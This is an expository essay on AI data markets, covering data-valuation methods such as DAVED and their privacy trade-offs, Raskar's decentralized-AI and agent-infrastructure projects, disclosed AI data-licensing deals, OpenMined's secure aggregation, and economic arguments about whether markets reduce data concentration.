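Raskar and a different set of coauthors had another objection. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *DAVED*, argue that choosing records by their effect on a validation set overfits to that set. With a single validation X-ray, the buyer would simply collect X-rays that resemble it. For linear models with d features, noise variance σ² and n_val validation examples, they proved that choosing data to minimise validation error can, in the worst case, add a test error of order

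σ² d / n_val.

With 512 features and 100 validation examples, this is about five times the noise variance, up to a constant factor. The buyer would do about as well by training on the validation examples alone.

The theorem applies to a buyer who finds the set with the lowest validation error. Lu and colleagues treat buying the data with the highest Data Shapley scores as an indirect way of finding that set, but the three-owner example shows that data with high scores may not even produce a good validation result. A larger validation set would reduce the overfitting, but high-scoring data could still produce a poor validation result.

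### Selection by experimental design

DAVED, short for Data Acquisition Via Experimental Design, does not use validation labels. It borrows from experimental design, a branch of statistics used to choose which measurements to make before anyone knows their outcomes. The buyer provides a budget and some unlabelled cases, such as a patient's own chest X-ray. The platform chooses records to buy, trains a model on them and predicts the labels for the buyer's cases.

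If the model is linear in the features, the expected error depends on which records the buyer chooses but not on their labels. Let x_j be the features of record j, c_j its price and w_j equal to 1 if the buyer chooses it and 0 otherwise. The aim is to minimise

(1/m) Σ_i x_iᵀ I(w)⁺ x_i, where I(w) = Σ_j w_j x_j x_jᵀ,

over the buyer's m cases x_i, while keeping Σ w_j c_j within the budget. I(w) records how much information the chosen data provides in each direction, and the superscript + means a generalised inverse. The total is large if one of the buyer's cases lies in a direction that the chosen records barely cover.

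Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard, so the method builds up an approximate answer:

1. Start with equal weights on all records and compute P, the inverse of the information matrix.
2. Have each seller score its records by g_j = (1/m) Σ_i (x_iᵀ P x_j)² and divide each score by the record's price.
3. Increase the weight of the record with the highest result and shrink all the other weights slightly.
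4. Update P to include that record, and repeat from step 2.
5. At the end, draw records at random according to their weights until the budget runs out.

If P is the identity matrix and the buyer's case is (1, 0), a record at (1, 0) scores 1 and a record at (0, 1) scores 0. A record at (2, 0) scores 4, so a platform would have to fix the scale of the features to stop sellers from inflating them. Buyers pay the prices sellers ask. DAVED chooses what to buy at those prices but does not determine what they should be.

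Lu and colleagues compared DAVED with seven other valuation methods on synthetic data and four medical datasets, averaging the results across 100 buyers. Of those seven, Data-OOB performed best on all the medical datasets. It scores a record using models trained without that record and, like DAVED, needs no separate validation set. The table gives mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Prediction | Records on sale | Random choice | Data-OOB | DAVED |
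|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 12,000 | 1,309 | 1,020 | 785 |
| Length of hospital stay (MIMIC) | 35,000 | 284 | 216 | 171 |
| Length of hospital stay (MIMIC) | 1,000 | 301 | 170 | 207 |
| Skin tone from photographs | 15,000 | 1.49 | 1.35 | 0.67 |
| Rating from drug reviews | 3,500 | 21.4 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

DAVED did better on four of the five datasets, but four other methods beat it on the small hospital dataset. Data Shapley was too slow for all but the smallest datasets, and its error of 295 on that hospital dataset was barely below that of random choice. The bone-age result is a clear relative improvement, but taking square roots gives a typical error of about 28 months, compared with 32 for Data-OOB. These averages cover purchases of no more than 100 X-rays, and a model with errors this large would be of little use in a clinic.

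The method is also better suited to a buyer with a question about one patient than to a company building a general product. Errors tended to rise as the buyer added cases, and Lu and colleagues recommend using one to eight at a time. The diagnostics company in the 2019 example would serve thousands of future patients, and it doesn't yet have their X-rays.

Doing without labels has a cost as well, because the score can't distinguish a correct diagnosis from a wrong one. When cheaper records had noisier labels, DAVED still had the lowest error on bone age, but its full version lost to Data-OOB on drug reviews. Zhu and colleagues make the opposite choice. They check each label against a classifier trained on a small set of trusted examples, 300 in most of their experiments. For the features, their score is

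average similarity to the trusted examples − average similarity to the other training records,

which is almost the relevance-minus-overlap rule that the 2019 paper borrowed from feature selection. Their method ranked first in six of eight tests at finding corrupted records. But someone has to supply the trusted examples, and calculating the overlap means comparing records from different sellers with one another.

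### What buyers and sellers reveal

All three of the group's methods keep the original files with the seller, but none has a formal privacy guarantee. In the 2022 method, the broker learns the buyer's and seller's variances, and the seller learns the buyer's principal components. The buyer can hide these components among extra directions. Otherwise, a company looking for scans of a rare disease may reveal its product plans to every seller it approaches.

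The 2024 queries carry the same risk for buyers, and sellers may reveal more than they intend. Measuring overlap takes only ten numbers from a seller. If a seller returned its full results for all ten directions, a buyer could reconstruct the 512-by-512 covariance matrix of the seller's data from 52 queries with independent directions. A real query with 19 decoys would cover up to 200 of the 512 directions, so the decoys that protect against dishonest sellers also give a dishonest buyer more information. Lu and colleagues expect their design to prevent anyone from reconstructing the images, but they acknowledge that it offers no formal guarantee and suggest adding differential privacy (calibrated random noise) or encryption.

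DAVED reveals the most information. Sellers need the features of the buyer's cases to calculate their scores, so a patient looking for a diagnosis would have to send a numerical description of their X-ray to every hospital in the market. In each round, the seller of the winning record sends that record's features to the platform. Lu and colleagues recommend two to five times as many rounds as records to be bought. A buyer who pays for ten records could therefore cause the platform to collect the features of up to 50. These features resemble the intermediate outputs in split learning, from which attackers have often reconstructed the original data.

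The starting matrix P can reveal information too. In the main experiments it depended on all the sellers' data, which they would have to combine somehow. A more private version starts without any seller data, and Lu and colleagues report that it still gave reasonable results on drug reviews.

Sellers can at least withhold their labels until the sale, because DAVED doesn't use them to choose records. This protects sellers of medical images, since a buyer who obtained the features for free would still have to pay specialists for the diagnoses.

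## Data markets within Raskar's case for decentralized AI, and the paper's reception

Choosing a seller is one step in a larger plan that Raskar's group calls decentralized AI. Singh, Lu and colleagues set out the plan in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, a whitepaper from June 2024 or later with Raskar as last author. As in the 2019 paper, their starting concern is that a few large organisations hold most of the data and computing power AI needs.

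### What Raskar means by decentralized AI

Decentralized AI lets people and organisations work together without central oversight when each holds part of what a project needs. A hospital might supply patient records, a university the computing power, and a startup the model. Singh and colleagues think federated learning does not go far enough, because it usually has a central server in charge, relies on data owners to do the computing as well, and covers only model training.

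Raskar and coauthors don't want to abolish large intermediaries. They compare their plan to the internet, where big companies provide useful services but anyone who follows the shared standards can put up a website.

The whitepaper divides the work into five problems: keeping data private, verifying what participants contribute, giving them a reason to take part, coordinating them without a central authority, and making the system usable by people who aren't experts. Data markets address the problem of participation, since payment gives owners a reason to share their data. Singh and colleagues describe the way AI companies already buy data as a "broker-like system", and they want buyers and sellers to deal with each other directly.

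Most people have no time to negotiate with buyers, so the whitepaper suggests that cooperatives or data unions could do it for them. Software could handle routine decisions, such as how long a buyer may keep data, and refer important ones to a vote. Patients could state their preferences once for each kind of use, rather than being asked about every new study. They could also leave one collective and take their data to another.

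Other descriptions of the programme give markets more prominence. The MIT Media Lab's project page, *Decentralized AI*, lists them first among the four parts of its vision. In *Unlocking Decentralized AI and Vision*, an August 2024 talk at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, Raskar named data markets as the component that would supply the incentives.

### What carried over from 2019

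The 2019 paper listed incentives, ease, trust and regulation as obstacles to data sharing. The first three have close counterparts in the whitepaper, where usability corresponds to ease, and privacy and verification correspond to trust. The whitepaper has no separate heading for regulation. Both papers also discuss consent and the problem of valuing data that a buyer cannot see. The whitepaper treats the right to be forgotten as a research problem.

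The whitepaper largely drops the government's role. It omits the national exchange nodes and "clean data" credits suggested in 2019, and it also leaves out data as labor and the idea that data should be "sold once". Collectives govern instead, with help from "super-nodes", participants with plenty of computing power that would enforce the rules.

Singh and colleagues also discuss drawbacks that the 2019 paper does not list. Paying for data may discourage people who now share it for free. Without a central authority, it is harder to establish who is at fault when something goes wrong, and so harder to meet the 2019 guidelines on traceability and recourse. A decentralized system can also become centralized again, as happened in cryptocurrency when a few exchanges gained control of much of the trading. To counter this, the whitepaper proposes open standards that let users switch providers, but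 it gives no evidence that these would be enough.

### From data markets to AI agents

In 2025 the group turned to AI agents, programs in which a model pursues a goal by using tools and reacting to the results. Raskar directs Project NANDA (Networked AI Agents in Decentralized Architecture), which builds shared infrastructure so that agents from different organisations can find and deal with one another. *Beyond DNS* (2025) describes the project's central index as a counterpart to the system that turns website names into addresses. The index leads to a signed record of what an agent can do and how to reach it. The design's five guarantees cover matters such as fast lookup and privacy, but not the price of data.

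Raskar still worries about concentration, but now of control over AI agents. In a talk that Walsh reports in *Who will own the AI agent economy?*, he said that nine out of ten paths lead to corporate control. His remedy still involves markets, though mostly for services that agents buy from one another. *The Trust Fabric* (Balija, Singal and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching tiny automatic payments to ordinary web requests, so that one agent can pay another for a completed task or a single use of a database. The paper mentions data pricing only in passing, and a payment system doesn't help anyone decide how much to pay.

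Project NANDA calls that question "knowledge pricing" in its plans and places it in the second of three phases, alongside other kinds of commerce between agents. Charles Lu, lead author of both 2024 valuation papers, was due to speak on it at the *NANDA Summit + Hackathon-Demos at MIT* (2026). His selection suggests some continuity with the earlier work, but the programme lists only his name and the talk's title.

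A paper from June 2026 makes an explicit connection. Gao, Gorskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Data Facts*, propose a short public description that an agent can attach to a dataset it holds. If a hospital's agent published one for its X-rays, a buyer's agent would use it like this:

1. It finds the hospital's agent in the index and follows a link to the description.
2. It reads what the dataset contains and whether access is public, semi-private or private.
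3. It subtracts the time of the last update from the current time, and rejects the data if the result exceeds a limit the hospital has set.
4. It obtains permission if necessary and fetches the data through a gateway.
5. It computes a digital fingerprint of what it received and compares this with the published one.

The fingerprint shows whether the file has changed since the hospital described it, but not whether the diagnoses in it are right. The description has no field for price, relevance or diversity. A buyer could learn that the X-rays exist and are up to date, but couldn't tell if they duplicate X-rays it already has.

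Gao and colleagues cite the group's valuation papers but say that all such work "assumes data is already accessible". That is not true of the 2022 and 2024 measures, which were meant to let a buyer compare sellers without access to their files. Adding those scores to the description seems an obvious next step, though each buyer would need its own scores.

In the main experiment, agents answered questions about how many of 20 customers belonged to each of three membership tiers. They got every answer right when they could query a database and 35.2% right when they had to guess. Permission and retrieval worked in all 420 attempts, but the result is little evidence of how a market would work, since the agents didn't have to choose between sellers or pay for anything.

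A group at the University of Southern California has worked on the missing step. Yao, Barahimi and Ravi (2026), in *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents*, describe how an agent can judge a document before paying for it:

1. The agent sends its question to several sellers, and each encrypts its best document so that neither side can decrypt it alone.
2. The agent computes a relevance score on the encrypted document, along with a fingerprint of the text.
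3. Each seller checks that the results give away nothing more, then helps the agent decrypt them.
4. The chosen seller encrypts the document again with a new key, and proves that this key will unlock the text with that fingerprint.
5. The agent locks its payment in a contract on a blockchain. The seller can collect the money only by revealing the key, and the agent gets a refund if the seller misses the deadline.

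This comes closer to valuing data without revealing it than anything in the 2019 paper, and it needs no broker. But the sellers see the agent's question, so a company could still reveal its plans by asking. A seller could also write a false document that scores well, because the score measures relevance rather than truth.

### The paper's influence

The 2019 paper's influence is easiest to trace in later work from Raskar's own group, where it is slight. In 2022, Amiri and colleagues took its idea that a dataset's value depends on the buyer and built this into their formulas. Lu and colleagues, in their comparison of eight measures, use none of its methods or definitions and cite it only once, as one of three references for the claim that decentralized markets may be fairer and more efficient.

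The later papers cite these successors rather than the 2019 proposal. Singh and colleagues cite the comparison of measures, and Gao and colleagues cite the valuation papers. Researchers elsewhere have also discussed the 2022 formulas, because formulas can be tested by others. Xu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues do so mainly to point out the formulas' limits.

### The market that developed

AI companies started paying for data, but not in the way the paper proposed. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) collected 73 publicly disclosed deals in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of them, Google in six and Perplexity in three. The sellers were mostly organisations that already held large collections, such as news publishers, image libraries and online forums.

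| Feature of the deal | Number out of 73 |
|---|---|
| Amount not disclosed | 57 |
| Amount disclosed | 16 |
| Some revenue shared with the people who made the data | 6 |
| Under litigation | 4 |

The disclosed amounts in deals without revenue sharing total $677.3 million. Only one of the six deals with revenue sharing has a public figure, $2,500. Reddit had earned $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

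Prices are mostly fixed sums agreed in private. News Corp, for example, accepted about $250 million over five years. A fixed price does not rise if the data proves more useful than expected, and because the deals are private, smaller publishers have little idea what to ask for. NITI Aayog described the same problem in India in 2018.

The sample is biased toward deals between large companies, which are more likely to make the news. Small firms may be making unreported data purchases, and some of the 57 undisclosed amounts may include generous payments to creators. But the known deals don't show a market that has opened AI to small firms. Jia and colleagues blame lost records of where data came from, unequal bargaining power and poor ways of finding a price.

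They would train small models for the buyer's task on samples of each dataset, then estimate how much the full dataset would improve a large model. This measures usefulness more directly than Raskar's group does by comparing principal components, but someone has to give the testing system access to the samples and pay for the computing.

### OpenMined's alternative

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has a design closer to the 2019 proposal. The design, described in *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025), sends the computation to the data. A researcher or company proposes a program, a budget and privacy conditions. Each data owner decides whether to take part, runs the program on its own machine and passes on an intermediate result. Other computers then combine the results and release only the total.

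One way to do this uses three coordinators. An owner with the result x picks three random-looking numbers that satisfy

x = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ (mod 2⁶⁴),

and sends one to each coordinator. Each coordinator adds up the numbers it has received from all the owners. Adding the three sums then gives the overall total, although no coordinator has seen any owner's result. Unlike the server in split learning, the coordinators learn only the total unless they pool what they hold.

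The design has had some practical use. Four outside researchers analysed more than 80 million data points from LinkedIn and Dailymotion without seeing the raw records. In another test, 1,000 nodes representing individual users computed their average sleep score in about 59 seconds.

The LinkedIn study also showed that a preview can be misleading. The researchers wrote their programs using mock data, which was smaller and cleaner than the real data and had few extreme values. Their analysis ran into problems on the real records, and they had to revise it over several requests. A company that judges a hospital's data by a handful of sample X-rays could make a similar mistake, but it would have already paid by the time it found out.

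Wagh and colleagues present their system as infrastructure for data markets, but their experiments test computation and privacy, not prices. LinkedIn and Dailymotion made their data available for an audit, not for sale. In a third experiment, six language models pooled their answers to a multiple-choice test and scored 87.5%, compared with 84.8% for the best single model. Three of the models had a combined weight of 0.999, so the other three apparently added almost nothing, and a market would need a rule for whether to pay for them.

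### Whether markets reduce concentration

Even a well-designed market might strengthen the companies that already have the most data. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi, Malekian and Ozdaglar give the main economic reason in *Too Much Data* (2022), which Wagh and colleagues cite. One person's data reveals something about other people, which lowers the price everyone can get.

In an invented example, two sisters each value the privacy of their health data at $10. A buyer with one sister's data can infer 64% of what it wants to know about the other. If neither has sold, each would want at least $10 for her data. But a sister who expects the other to sell expects to lose $6.40 worth of privacy whatever she does. Selling her own data would cost her only the remaining $3.60, so she would accept that much.

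The buyer can therefore offer each sister $3.60. If full information about each sister is worth $5 to the buyer, the buyer pays $7.20 in total for information worth $10. Together the sisters lose privacy they value at $20, and each ends up $6.40 worse off than if neither had sold, even though both agreed to the price.

The effect also favours established companies over startups with no data. A company that already holds data on many similar people can infer most of what it wants to know about the next person, who then has little privacy left to protect from it and may sell their data cheaply. Keeping the files with their owners doesn't solve this, because the buyer can make the same inferences from a trained model.

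Wagh and colleagues argue that their system makes the market account for privacy costs. Adding calibrated noise to the results can limit what one sister's record reveals, including about the other sister. But it cannot hide a pattern that appears in thousands of records, and the buyer may need only that pattern to make a good guess about someone who never took part.

Collective bargaining is a better reply. If the sisters negotiated together, they would refuse anything below $20 and the buyer would offer no more than $10, so the harmful sale would not happen. The data unions that Singh and colleagues suggest could do this for larger groups. But a union would have to include most of the people whose data reveals something about its members. Singh and colleagues also want members to be free to leave with their data, which would let a buyer make separate offers again.

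Rich buyers can also outbid small ones. The usual answer is that data can be sold more than once, so a hospital that licenses its X-rays to Google can still license them to a startup, perhaps at a lower price. This works unless the large buyer pays for exclusivity. A rule that data be "sold once" would prevent the second sale if it meant that each dataset could have only one buyer.

Privacy protection can also make data scarce again. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that when a system adds noise to protect people, every query uses up part of a fixed privacy budget, leaving less for other buyers. A large company could use up the whole budget before a small one runs any queries.

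The survey's editors and authors are still fairly hopeful, because no company yet dominates the market for AI data. They suggest that sellers could compete under shared public rules that no single firm controls. But they cite a study of a vehicle rental marketplace that first let owners set prices, then began setting them centrally. Owners' total revenue rose and customers paid less, although owners earned less per hour of rental. A central operator can sometimes set better prices because it has more information, and a market without a broker loses that advantage.

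A market could help small firms directly by reserving part of the privacy budget for them or giving them a discount. Either measure would conflict with the 2019 paper's neutrality guideline, under which a market should not favour particular buyers.
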